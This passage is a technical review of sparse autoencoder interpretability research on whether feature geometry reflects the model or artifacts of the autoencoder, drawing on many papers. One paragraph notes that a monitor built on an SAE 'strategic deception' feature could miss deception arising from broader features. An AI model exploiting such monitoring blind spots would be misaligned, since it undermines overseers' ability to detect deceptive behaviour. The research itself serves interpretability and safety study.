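One way to test whether features inherit a pattern from the model is to remove the pattern's supposed source from the activations and train a new sparse autoencoder on the result. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, did this for dense features, which they define as features active on more than 10% of tokens. Dense features are a problem for a method that is supposed to find rare, specific concepts. Some researchers suspected that training produced them by accident, and had added penalties to the loss to remove them.

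Sun and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the final layer of Gemma 2 2B. They zeroed the part of every activation that lay in the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense features, then trained a second SAE on what was left. As a control, they trained a third SAE on the original activations after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense features. The second SAE learned almost no dense features, while the control SAE still learned many. The result was the same for SAEs with 16,384 features and with 32,768.

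This comparison distinguishes inherited structure from added structure much better than a correlation could, because all three runs used the same training method and only the activations changed. If the TopK objective produced dense features by itself, they should have come back. Longer training didn't remove dense features, and their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

The control matched the number of features removed, but dense features probably account for more of the variance than an equal number of rare ones. A fairer control would have removed an equally variable subspace that contained no dense features. The experiment also concerns a subspace and how often features in it are active, so it doesn't test single directions or the angles between them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE may learn mixtures of dense features that span the right subspace without lining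 up with the model's own directions, because dense features are active together so often that training puts little pressure on the SAE to separate them.

The angles between dense features in fact seem to come partly from the SAE. Sun and colleagues gave each feature i a score,

s_i = max over j of [cos(enc_i, enc_j) × cos(dec_i, dec_j)]

where enc and dec are the encoder and decoder vectors. Two features that point in opposite directions have cosines near −1 in both places, so the product is near 1. (Two near-copies would score just as high, but they found none.) Most features active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, and the trend held for GPT-2 as well as Gemma, and for JumpReLU SAEs as well as TopK ones.

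The likely reason is that these SAEs do not allow negative numbers in the code. If the model stores a quantity that can be positive or negative along one line, the SAE needs one feature for each half. Nelson and colleagues describe a variant of TopK, due to Zhu and others, that keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, including negative ones, so one feature can cover the whole line. The SAE inherits the line from the model, but the 180-degree angle between two features depends on whether the SAE allows negative entries. A researcher who assumed the angle came from the model would count two opposed concepts where the model may have one variable.

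Sun and colleagues also compared dense features with properties of the activations that can be measured without an SAE. One pair of opposite features consistently reconstructed most of the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. Each had a cosine similarity above 0.75 to the component. Both features remained when the L0 or the dictionary size changed, and few others like them appeared. These features do inherit a direction from the activations, but it is a special case, because any SAE that missed a direction with that much variance would reconstruct the activations poorly. The features along it also had no obvious meaning.

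A comparison across layers also suggests that the subspace spanned by dense features belongs to the model. Sun and colleagues measured the angles between these subspaces in SAEs for different layers of Gemma 2 2B. The subspaces overlapped heavily throughout layers 10 to 22, although each layer had its own SAE. Subspaces spanned by 100 random non-dense features were nearly at right angles from layer to layer. Because the residual stream carries its contents forward, a subspace that belonged to the model would persist across layers, and it is hard to see why separate SAEs would otherwise produce the same one.

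Some dense features may come from the sampled text instead, since several of them track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or document. But one pair in the final layer tracked how uncertain the model was about the next token, and removing the pair's direction from the residual stream made the model more certain. The effect shrank a lot when Sun and colleagues froze the step that rescales activations before the output, which suggests that the model uses this direction to control its confidence. Removing a pattern that existed only in the sampled text would not change the model's confidence. However, Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones.

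### Parallelograms, clusters and spread

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li and colleagues reported three patterns, but the evidence for them comes from different places:

| Pattern | In the SAE's directions | In the model's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Parallelograms | Mostly noise | Clear in layer 0, after cleaning |
| Features that are active together lie close together | Strong in layer 12 | Not tested |
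| Uneven spread across dimensions | Strong, especially in layer 12 | Much weaker |

For inheritance we would want the same pattern in both columns, and no row has that.

The parallelograms are the closest to a property of the model itself. Li and colleagues looked for them in layer 0 activations, which many SAE features should closely resemble because they correspond to single tokens. At first, the vectors from Austria to Vienna and from Switzerland to Bern were far from parallel, partly because "Switzerland" is much longer than the other words.

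To remove such distractions, they used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the projection that best separates labelled groups relative to the variation within each group. The groups were relations such as "country to capital", and after the projection the steps for each relation formed a tight cluster. Some of that improvement is automatic, because the method uses the labels to maximize this kind of separation. A test on word pairs left out of the fit would show how much of the improvement holds for new pairs.

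Even if all of it is, this is evidence that the model has the geometry, not that the dictionary inherits it. The search among decoder directions may have failed because word length and similar distractions hid the parallelograms there too, or because the SAE lost them. Repeating the search on decoder directions with these distractions removed would help to decide between the two explanations, but Li and colleagues don't report doing so.

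To measure how well their feature clusters match the geometry, Li and colleagues grouped the features again by the angles between decoder directions and compared the two groupings. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above that for shuffled labels. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's cluster from its direction. On features it had not trained on, it scored 74 standard deviations above the result for random directions.

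Such numbers measure how safely we can rule out chance, not how close the match is. An SAE could also produce the match by itself. Suppose the model has features for "blue", "square" and "circle", all at right angles to each other, and the SAE learns the composites "blue square" and "blue circle". Their directions lie close together because both contain "blue". Both also tend to occur in documents about coloured shapes, so they are active in the same blocks of text. The SAE has then produced a cluster of features that fire together and point in similar directions, even though the model's own features had no clusters.

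A simple check, using no SAE, is to average the model's activations over blocks of code and over blocks of ordinary prose and see whether the two kinds of text occupy different regions. They probably do. But attributing the finer clusters to the model as well would require showing that the activations predict those clusters too.

The third pattern is that the decoder directions spread unevenly over the space. Li and colleagues computed the variance of the directions along each principal component, ranked the variances from largest to smallest, and found that they fell roughly as a power of the rank. The exponent was −0.47 in layer 12 and −0.24 in layer 0. At those rates, the hundredth variance would be about 11% of the first in layer 12 and about 33% in layer 0. Randomly scattered directions would give a much flatter curve.

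Li and colleagues also compared the dictionary with activations, and the curve for activations fell off much more slowly. The dictionary's stronger pattern would count against inheritance if the two curves measured the same thing, but they don't quite. The dictionary's curve includes each direction once, at length 1, whether the feature is active on half of all tokens or on one in a million, while the variance of activations depends heavily on common features and on how strongly they fire. The curves could therefore differ even if every decoder direction matched a model feature exactly. A fairer comparison would weight each direction by how often and how strongly its feature is active. Li and colleagues say they have not explained why any of the structure forms.

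### An image model's dictionary

The uniqueness theorem favours dictionaries whose directions are as close to right angles as possible, and the simplest account of superposition predicts that a model's own features will be arranged the same way to limit interference. If a trained dictionary moves away from that arrangement, something in the activations may be causing the change. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that this happened in an SAE for DINOv2, a model that learns from images without labels.

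Fel and colleagues' dictionary has 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions. Eight features are active per token, which here is usually an image patch, and the explained variance is above 0.88. They compared the dictionary with random directions and with an approximation to a Grassmannian frame, the arrangement that minimizes the largest cosine similarity. The trained dictionary was further from this ideal than the random one. Most pairs of directions were still nearly perpendicular, but more of them had large positive or negative cosines, and the directions were concentrated in fewer dimensions. Fel and colleagues suggest that this happens because the activations vary more in some dimensions than in others, and the SAE puts more directions where they vary most.

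This would be good evidence for inheritance from an ordinary SAE, but theirs has an extra constraint. To make the features more stable, Fel and colleagues required every decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations. They grouped the activations from 1.4 million images around 128,000 centres and set

D = SC

where C holds the centres and each row of S contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. If the activations form clusters or favour some dimensions, averages of them will tend to do so too. So this dictionary takes some of its geometry from the model by design, and its shape can't tell us how much an unconstrained SAE would inherit.

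Fel and colleagues also tested whether features that are active together lie close together, as Li and colleagues had found for text. The correlation was 0.28, which accounts for only 8% of the variation. The two studies can't be compared directly, partly because one counts features active in the same token and the other counts features active in the same stretch of text. Still, the weak correlation is a reason not to take Li and colleagues' figure of 954 standard deviations as evidence of a strong relationship.

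Even a weak correlation might not need an explanation in terms of concepts. If Z holds the codes for all tokens, then

Σ (ZᵀZ)_ij (d_i · d_j) = Σ ‖x̂‖²

where the first sum runs over all pairs of features and the second over tokens. The left side multiplies how strongly two features fire together by how closely their directions agree, and the right side is always positive. Fel and colleagues suggest that a positive relation may therefore be built into any method that reconstructs activations as weighted sums. The identity doesn't quite establish that, because the left side also pairs each feature with itself, and those terms are positive whatever the geometry. But it is a reason to compare such correlations with those of an SAE trained on structureless data before crediting the model with them.

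Similar caution applies to their finding that features important for the same task lie closer together than random ones. They trained linear probes for three tasks (classifying images, outlining objects and estimating depth) and took the 100 most important features for each. A feature's importance depends partly on the dot product between its direction and the probe's weights, so features that score highly against the same few weight vectors will tend to point in similar directions, whether or not the model groups them.

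The evidence about position in the image is better, because Fel and colleagues measured it both with an SAE and directly from the activations. Three SAE features were active across the whole dataset and marked whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. For the direct measurement, linear decoders were trained to read each patch's position from the activations. The position vectors needed many dimensions in the early layers, but by the last layers they lay in a two-dimensional plane. So the model has a small positional subspace, and the SAE found features in it. But the SAE has three features for this plane, and the plane does not determine which three directions they take.

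### Mendel's argument

Li and colleagues cite an argument by Jake Mendel, an interpretability researcher, that the positions of feature vectors carry information that superposition does not explain. In the simplest version of superposition, two features have a non-zero cosine similarity only because there isn't room for all of them to be at right angles. Particular features then end up close together by accident, and any other nearly perpendicular arrangement would work equally well.

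Mendel tests this idea by asking what it would take to explain an activation space to someone else. If we had a perfect SAE, with no reconstruction error and a precise description of every feature, we could tell a colleague what each feature means, when it is active, and that the directions are nearly perpendicular but otherwise random. If superposition fully explained the activation space, the colleague could use this to build a space that worked as well as the original. Mendel claims that the copy would be missing something. The features for days of the week lie around a circle in the right order in the original, and related features form neighbourhoods, but the copy would scatter them. We could also send the decoder matrix, but it would be a large table of numbers that neither we nor the colleague understood.

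One reply is that the simplest version of superposition is a straw man, because superposition allows for some structure. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that always appeared together ended up with similar directions when they could not be orthogonal. One could then add the cosine similarity of every pair of features to the description, which would fix the whole arrangement up to a rotation. But a table of billions of cosines is no more of an explanation than the decoder matrix. We could learn from it that "Monday" is near "Tuesday", but not why, or what the model gains from it.

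The argument is persuasive as a criticism of superposition but weaker as support for inheritance, because much of the evidence comes from dictionaries. Two-dimensional maps of decoder directions show neighbourhoods of related features, and when a larger SAE replaces one feature with several specific ones, the new directions usually stay close to the old. Random positions would not produce these patterns, but an SAE that built composite features of the "blue square" kind would, so neither pattern shows that the arrangement comes from the model.

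Mendel is open to the possibility that SAE features are not the model's units. In a space where the distance between any two sentences matches how much they differ in meaning, a sentence about blue boats would be near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about boats. A method that looks for clusters would find both groups and might report "blue" and "boat" as features. The groups and the distances between them would be real properties of the space, but the space would not be built from a "blue" direction and a "boat" direction, and a better theory of it might not mention features at all. If SAE training works like clustering, a dictionary could inherit much of the model's geometry even if none of its features matched anything the model uses.

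## The view that the autoencoder adds structure of its own

An SAE's encoder determines the region of activation space in which each feature is active, and the encoder's design limits the shape of that region. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that every design therefore assumes something about how concepts are laid out in activation space. Where the assumption is wrong, the SAE misses concepts or merges them, so its features depend on the design as well as the model.

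### What an encoder assumes

In a ReLU SAE, a feature with encoder vector w and bias b is active on an input x when w · x + b is positive, so it is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU adds a threshold, which shifts the boundary but keeps it flat. Both designs therefore build in the assumption that a flat boundary can separate each concept from all the others.

A weak concept surrounded by stronger ones violates this assumption. Suppose four concepts are single points in a plane, with A at (1, 1) and the others at (4, 1), (1, 4) and (−2, −2). A is the average of the other three, so its score is the average of their scores, whatever w and b are. If A's score is positive, at least one of the others must be positive too, so no ReLU feature can respond to A alone. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove the general rule in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning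 and Neuron Interpretation* that one ReLU feature can isolate a concept exactly when the smallest convex region around the concept's activations does not touch the smallest convex region around all other activations.

A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k highest-scoring features for each token. If the biases are zero, doubling x doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the selection depends only on the direction of x. TopK therefore assumes that concepts differ in direction. It also assumes that every concept needs the same number of features, because k is the same for every token.

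Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on synthetic data. They made clusters of points in a plane, some weak and some strong, so that a flat boundary could isolate only the strong ones. They scored features by F1, which is 1 when a feature is active on all of a cluster's points and no others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on a strong cluster but never more than 0.5 on a weak one. TopK features did somewhat poorly on both.

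Their other test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. The TopK SAE used the same number of features, k, on all five, and its error on a cluster fell below 20% of that cluster's variance only once k exceeded the cluster's dimension. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more features on the higher-dimensional clusters and did not have this problem.

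Hindupur and colleagues then built an SAE called SpaDE to handle both cases. Each of its encoder vectors w_i is a point in activation space, and the code depends on the squared distance from x to each point:

z = sparsemax(−λ d), with d_i = ‖x − w_i‖²

Sparsemax subtracts the same amount from every score and sets any negative results to 0, with the amount chosen so that the results add up to 1. For example, scores of −0.1, −0.3 and −2 become 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Only the points nearest to x get nonzero values, and the number of active features can vary from token to token. SpaDE's best features scored an F1 of 1 on both the weak and the strong cluster, and on parts of speech in a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial grammar.

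SpaDE also relies on an assumption, that distance separates concepts. It sometimes split one synthetic concept into two. The tests suited it because each example belonged to only one concept, as Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge. The tests therefore give little evidence of how SpaDE would handle activations that fit the sparse-sum claim.

SpaDE also changes what a feature is, which matters more for the question of geometry. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes methods that treat concepts as directions from those that treat them as points. Moving the origin can change the angle between two points but not the distance between them. The autoencoder's design therefore affects whether the angle between two features is meaningful.

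Several ReLU features together can sometimes isolate a concept that a single feature cannot. In the example above, three flat boundaries can enclose A, so that all three features are active together only on A's tokens. Zhang and colleagues prove that some group of ReLU features can isolate a concept exactly when no other concept's activations fall inside the smallest convex region around its own. This condition is hard to meet for hierarchies, where the examples of a specific concept may lie in the middle of those of a general one. Even where the condition holds, the proof shows only that suitable features could exist, not that training would find them.

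### Scoring by direction instead of size

Nearly all SAEs score a feature by the dot product of its encoder vector w with the activation x, which equals ‖w‖‖x‖ times the cosine of the angle between them. A large activation can therefore score highly on a feature that is only loosely aligned with it. If w has length 1, an activation of length 100 at a cosine of 0.2 scores 20, while an activation of length 20 at a cosine of 0.9 scores 18, so a filter that keeps the largest scores would keep the worse match. Most recent transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, so the activation's length has little effect on the model's own computation.

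Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, a workshop paper, replaced the dot product with

s_i = e^β ‖x‖^a cos(x, w_i) + b_i

where training adjusts a and β. The score ignores length when a is 0 and is proportional to the dot product when a is 1. Training started from 0 and ended near 0.26 when all features shared one value. When each feature had its own, the average was about 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5. The low starting point may explain some of this.

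Naihin and Stambler trained standard and cosine-scored SAEs with 65,536 features on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Both reached an explained variance of 0.77. But when they used the single best feature to identify labelled concepts, such as the language of a text, accuracy was 67% with the standard SAE and 81% with the cosine-scored one. Only 8,661 features matched between the two dictionaries, meaning that they were active on the same tokens and pointed in similar directions. The other 55,789 active features in the standard SAE did 86% of their firing on the largest quarter of activations.

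Some of this mismatch would occur even if the score stayed the same, because Paulo and Belrose found that changing the random seed alone can replace most of a dictionary's features. Counting the matches between two standard SAEs trained with different seeds would show how much. The seed is unlikely to explain the gap in accuracy, though, because the gap held on average over three seeds. It shrank from 14.9 points to 2.0 when the researchers used only the matched features.

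The result also has exceptions. The gap was only 3.4 points on Gemma 2 2B, the standard SAE did better on sentiment, and the cosine score lost its advantage in the deep layers of three models that use a different kind of rescaling. The features of the two SAEs were about equally interpretable according to automated ratings, so the features tied to length may carry information that the probes did not test. Length is a real property of the activations, so a feature that tracks it does reflect something about them. But an SAE that uses most of its dictionary to represent a quantity the model mostly discards gives a distorted picture of what the model represents.

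### How absorption changes an angle

The sparsity penalty can change the directions an autoencoder learns, even when the model's features are perfectly linear. Let p be a general feature, such as "US city", and c a more specific one, such as "Detroit", which is present only when p is. Suppose the model represents them as perpendicular unit vectors, p = (1, 0) and c = (0, 1). A token about another US city has the activation (1, 0), and a token about Detroit has (1, 1).

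An SAE with the true directions, p and c, needs two active features for Detroit, so its L1 penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. Suppose the SAE replaces c with the composite d = (p + c)/√2, which is about (0.71, 0.71). Detroit's activation is √2 × d, so one active feature reconstructs it perfectly, with a penalty of about 1.41. The penalty for other cities is still 1. If one city token in five is about Detroit, the average penalty falls from 1.2 to about 1.08 with no loss of accuracy. The cosine similarity between the SAE's two directions is now 0.71, compared with 0 between p and c.

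A ReLU encoder can implement this exactly if the general feature has the encoder vector p − c = (1, −1), the composite has √2 c = (0, 1.41), and all biases are zero. The input (1, 0) then produces the code (1, 0), and the input (1, 1) produces (0, 1.41). The "US city" feature keeps its true decoder direction but switches off for Detroit. This is absorption, and it would also explain why the larger SAE's general female feature did not respond to "Lily". A researcher measuring the cosine similarity between the two features could get 0.71 from the decoder vectors or −0.71 from the encoder vectors when the true value is 0.

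The replacement adds no reconstruction error only because c never occurs without p. If c occurred alone, the activation would be (0, 1), which no sum of p and d with non-negative weights can equal. TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but their training also tends to favor the replacement, because using one feature for Detroit instead of two lets another feature be active, which can reduce the error.

Absorption can also create a cluster, as the composites "blue square" and "blue circle" did. If fifty cities each have their own vector c_i, at right angles to p and to one another, any two of the fifty composites (p + c_i)/√2 have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

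*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured absorption in features for the first letter of a word, using Google's Gemma Scope SAEs. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, as the calculation suggests. A wider SAE has more room for specific features, and a sparser one gains more from switching off the general feature.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A narrow SAE has the opposite trouble, because it lacks a separate feature for every concept. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that a feature which should track one concept then takes in part of a correlated concept that has no feature of its own. They trained an SAE with a single feature on activations built from two perpendicular directions, f₁ and f₂, in 50 dimensions. A quarter of the activations contained f₁, and the researchers varied how often f₂ accompanied it:

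| Chance of f₂ when f₁ is present | Chance of f₂ when f₁ is absent | What the SAE's feature learned |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | f₁ alone |
| 20% | 0% | f₁ plus some f₂ |
| 20% | 10% | f₁ plus some f₂, unless the L1 penalty was high |
| 10% | 20% | f₁ minus some f₂ |

Chanin and colleagues traced this to the reconstruction error, which a short calculation confirms. Suppose that f₁ occurs alone in 30% of activations and together with f₂ in 10%. Let the SAE's one feature have length 1, the same encoder and decoder vector, and an angle θ from f₁ towards f₂. The average squared error is

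0.3 sin²θ + 0.1 (1 − sin 2θ)

At θ = 0 the feature is exactly f₁, and the error is 0.10. The error falls to a minimum of about 0.070 at roughly 17 degrees. The tilt slightly worsens the reconstruction when f₁ is alone, but improves it by more when f₁ and f₂ are both present. In the hierarchical case, a stronger L1 penalty doesn't help, because adding a little f₂ to the encoder never makes the feature fire on more tokens.

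To look for hedging in language models, the researchers trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, added 64 new features and continued training for another 250 million. For comparison, they continued training a copy without the new features. If an old feature had also been representing a concept that now had its own feature, the old feature's decoder direction should move away from the new feature's. They measured how far the old directions had moved within the space spanned by the new features, then subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions.

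In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the result was much higher for dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, and it was still above zero at 65,536. In one example, a new feature responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost most of the new direction responded to "rel", the HTML attribute that such links use.

The random directions are a weak control because they mostly lie outside the dimensions where activations vary most. Training moves features mainly within those dimensions, and the new features lie there too, so unrelated drift could raise the score a little. Such drift would not obviously explain why the score falls so steeply as dictionaries grow.

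Absorption and hedging both change the angles between features. Changing the size of the dictionary does not solve this, because a larger dictionary has more absorption and a smaller one has more hedging.

### The wrong number of active features

A dictionary can have enough features and still mix them if too few may be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* tested this with five perpendicular features, of which two were present on average. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. The researchers then started another SAE from the correct answer but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that answer, and its versions of the other four features each gained a component of the first. When the researchers made the correlations negative, those components became negative too.

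A larger test had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 present on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true directions and the same L0 had 4.88. So the training objective favored the wrong dictionary. Researchers often compare SAE designs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, which can lead them to reject an SAE with the true directions. An L0 of 5 damaged all the features, while an L0 of 18 also caused errors but left many features correct.

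*Sparse but Wrong* also tracked the average size of the cosine similarity between decoder directions. In the synthetic data, this average was lowest at the true L0, because mixed features share components, which makes their directions more similar. SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B showed a similar pattern. Their average rose sharply when the L0 fell much below 200, and their features were best at identifying labelled concepts at an L0 near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

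This is direct evidence that a training setting changes angles in real dictionaries, since the activations were the same throughout. It is weaker evidence about which angles are right, because the lowest average similarity marks the best L0 only if the model's own features are close to perpendicular, which is part of what researchers want to find out. The concept labels provide a check without that assumption, but in one Gemma layer the similarity was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so it did not identify a precise value.

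A correct L0 isn't always enough either, as the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues showed.

### Features of the data

Besides distorting features that the model has, an SAE might produce features that the model doesn't have in any form. Imagine a network that draws animals in two stages. The first stage uses the request to set fifty variables, such as size, furriness and tail length. The second stage draws a picture from these variables, and nothing in it represents "giraffe" as such.

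Suppose we train an SAE on activations between the two stages, using requests for a thousand different animals. If each variable has its own perpendicular direction and a value of about 1, a code that uses the fifty variables has an L1 penalty of about 50. A code with a separate feature for each animal activates only one feature at a time, and its penalty is the length of the activation, √50, or about 7. An SAE with enough features would therefore learn a giraffe feature and an elephant feature. Each would have a clear meaning and reconstruct its activation well, but neither would be a variable that the second stage uses. Someone who understood the fifty variables could set them to draw a unicorn, but could not learn how to do so from a list of features for known animals.

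The reply is that language models perform many tasks but only a few on any one token. If an SAE with 65,536 features had to cover a thousand tasks, it would have about 65 for each, enough for fifty variables but far too few for a thousand animals. The limited dictionary would then push training towards the model's own variables. This is plausible, but a larger dictionary could have room for the animals. The argument also depends on the L0, since at the values most researchers use, a code with fifty active variables for one task leaves little room for anything else.

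An informal post, *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, raises the same worry about text. Suppose a model's training data excluded Wikipedia but the SAE's included it. The SAE might learn a feature for Wikipedia's citation format, although nothing in the model's training would have produced a direction for it. Or an SAE trained on transcripts of strategy games might learn a "strategic deception" feature when the model uses a broader feature for power dynamics. A monitor built on the narrow feature would miss deception that arises from the broader feature in other settings.

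The post proposes testing whether a researcher can tell five real SAE features from five invented ones with similar properties, using the model's weights and a single prompt but not the dataset. This is easy in the toy models of superposition, because the weights line up with the features. If it were impossible for a language model, we would have little reason to think that SAE features have a special relation to its weights. Heap and colleagues found that even untrained transformers yield features with good interpretability ratings, which makes the worry harder to dismiss.

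The dictionary's geometry can still be meaningful in the animal example, because the angles between SAE directions would come from the model even though the features did not. Giraffes and camels would have similar values for several of the fifty variables, so their directions would be close together.

### Repairs and what they assume

Each known distortion suggests a change to the SAE, and researchers have tried several. A Matryoshka SAE removes the incentive for absorption by requiring its first block of features to reconstruct activations on its own. Suppose the first block contains only the "US city" feature. For Detroit, whose activation is (1, 1), the block's squared error is 1 if the feature stays on and 2 if it switches off. Consistent with this, Bussmann and colleagues found that their Matryoshka SAE recovered a synthetic hierarchy that a standard SAE blurred.

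But a small first block is a narrow SAE, so hedging affects it. The best single feature for that block is tilted towards Detroit, for the same reason as in the 17-degree example. Chanin and colleagues noticed that hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general feature's encoder, while absorption subtracts some. In a synthetic hierarchy with one parent and three children, giving the inner block's loss a weight of 0.25 made the two errors nearly cancel.

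Chanin and colleagues then trained SAEs with five nested blocks on Gemma 2 2B and multiplied the loss weight by a constant for each step inward. SAEs trained with a constant of about 0.75 beat both the standard and the ordinary Matryoshka SAE on several but not all benchmarks. They also show that a single weight cannot always balance every feature, because the right weight depends on how the model's features occur together, which nobody knows in advance.

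Penalizing the cosine similarity between decoder directions directly discourages them from overlapping. Naihin and Stambler list OrtSAE, an orthogonal design from 2025, among the variants that change the dictionary's geometry. In the Detroit example, absorption reduces the L1 penalty by 0.59λ on each token about Detroit, where λ is the penalty's weight. A penalty of γ times the squared cosine would add 0.5γ to the loss, so a large enough γ removes the incentive for absorption.

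The same penalty would also apply where the model's own features are not perpendicular. Two directions 53 degrees apart have a squared cosine of 0.36. Training would push the dictionary's versions of them further apart if that reduced the penalty by more than it increased the reconstruction error. A dictionary trained this way can be useful, but its right angles aren't evidence that the model's features are perpendicular.

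*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) changes the encoder instead. Its SAE uses matching pursuit, an older method that picks the feature with the largest dot product with the activation, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats on what remains. Later choices depend on earlier ones, so the SAE can detect features that a single round of dot products would miss. The design assumes that features at different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular, while features at the same level may overlap. On synthetic trees built to fit this assumption, it preserved both kinds of angle, while the other SAEs tested, including Matryoshka, did not.

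This does not remove the incentive for composites. In the worked example, the activation is (3, 4, 1) and the "blue square" direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). "Blue square" has the largest dot product, 5, and subtracting its contribution leaves (0, 0, 1). One more step reconstructs the activation perfectly, for a total of two steps, whereas using separate "blue" and "square" features would take three. The method guarantees that the remainder is perpendicular to the feature just subtracted, but the next feature it picks may not be perpendicular to that feature.

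Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build the hierarchy into the dictionary. A feature that has a parent can be active only when the parent is. They found that this rule alone produces incorrect parent-child pairs. One parent feature responded to expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", but was also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a political feature was treated as its child. Cao and colleagues therefore also require each level of the tree, together with the levels above it, to reconstruct the activation. This pushes the parent's direction to align with the child's.

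At an L0 of 80, the SAE from Cao and colleagues matched or beat TopK and Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting. It also found more coherent parent-child pairs, although they judged the pairs by the same two conditions that the design enforces. The design introduces the assumption that a concept has only one parent. "Blue square" belongs under both "blue" and "square", but a tree can place it under only one of them.

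The last two designs also seem to differ on the angle between a general concept and a specific one. *From Flat to Hierarchical* predicts a right angle, whereas Cao and colleagues expect the two directions to align partly. Both could be right about the same model, because "the direction for Detroit" is ambiguous. It could mean c, the part that Detroit adds to "US city", which is 90 degrees from p, or p + c, the whole activation for Detroit, which is 45 degrees from p. If it means p + c, the composite that absorption produces has exactly the right direction, and the only error is that the "US city" feature fails to fire. Whether the SAE inherited the 45-degree angle or added it therefore depends on whether we count c or p + c as the model's feature.

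## The view that geometry survives in groups of features

The third view is that the model's geometry survives in groups of features, even where single features distort it. A dictionary can get every individual direction wrong and still contain a shape that belongs to the model. In the disc example, the original and rotated dictionaries had no direction in common, but both spanned the same disc. The best-known shapes of this kind are circles for the days of the week and the months of the year.

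### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues searched for such groups in SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In the simplest version of their method, they link two features whenever the cosine similarity of their decoder directions exceeds a threshold. Features joined by a chain of links form a cluster.

Suppose the model represents a concept as a two-dimensional shape. Two features could span the plane containing that shape, but both would have to be active on most inputs, and the sparsity penalty discourages that. Training should instead produce many features that point in different directions within the plane, each close to its neighbours.

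For each cluster, the researchers ran the SAE on the model's activations, set every feature outside the cluster to zero, and plotted the reconstructions along their principal components. In layer 7 of GPT-2, the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century each appeared in order around a circle, as did the days and months in Mistral. The circles were usually in the second and third components because the first tracked how strongly the cluster fired. The full shape is therefore closer to a cone.

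A circle in an SAE's reconstructions could still be an artifact of the SAE, so Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 day problems and 125 of 144 month problems correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, although it also has the circles.

The researchers took the activation at the day's token, reduced it to its five largest principal components, and fitted a linear map from these to a circle with the days evenly spaced in calendar order. They then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside that plane with its average over all the prompts. If the question asks for two days after Monday, replacing Monday's point with Thursday's should change the answer from Wednesday to Saturday. In early layers, this intervention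 shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation at that token.

A linear map from five dimensions can bring seven points fairly close to a circle in almost any order, so this result alone is weak evidence about the SAE. A second experiment used the plane from the SAE cluster in Mistral's layer 8, which the clustering had found without being given the order of the days. The measure was the original answer's score minus the new answer's, so a negative value means that the model now prefers the new answer. The SAE's plane gave −2.01 on average, against −2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the activations. When the researchers moved both planes to layer 6 without refitting them, the SAE's plane gave −2.32 and the other gave 0.03.

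This is strong evidence that a group of features can capture something the model uses. The experiment depends only on the plane the cluster spans, so it would have worked equally well if the features' directions within that plane were arbitrary.

It is less clear how common such groups are. When Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by how hard they were to split into simpler features, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. The researchers could not explain why they found so few other interpretable shapes. GPT-2's poor results also suggest that a model may have a circle without using it in its computations.

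### One direction or one plane

Engels and colleagues divide the LRH into two claims, that every feature lies along a line and that an activation is a sparse sum of features. They reject the first and keep the second, but allow planes and other small subspaces as well as lines. Lee and colleagues count the circles among the counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis.

If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, some of the earlier claims fail, but the probe claim holds for each day separately. A probe that points at Monday gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from every other day.

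The offset and steering claims do not hold for "the next day". The steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday point in directions 154 degrees apart, so no fixed vector can move every day forward by one. Moving forward a day is a rotation, which is still a linear map within the plane. The sparse-sum claim holds if two perpendicular directions with positive or negative weights count as the features, but any other perpendicular pair in the plane would work equally well.

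By that reasoning, one could call any two features a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues exclude such cases by calling a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent in this sense, but the coordinates of a point on a circle are not, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. The definition is purely statistical, so a shape can meet it even if the model never uses that shape.

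### Where curved shapes come from

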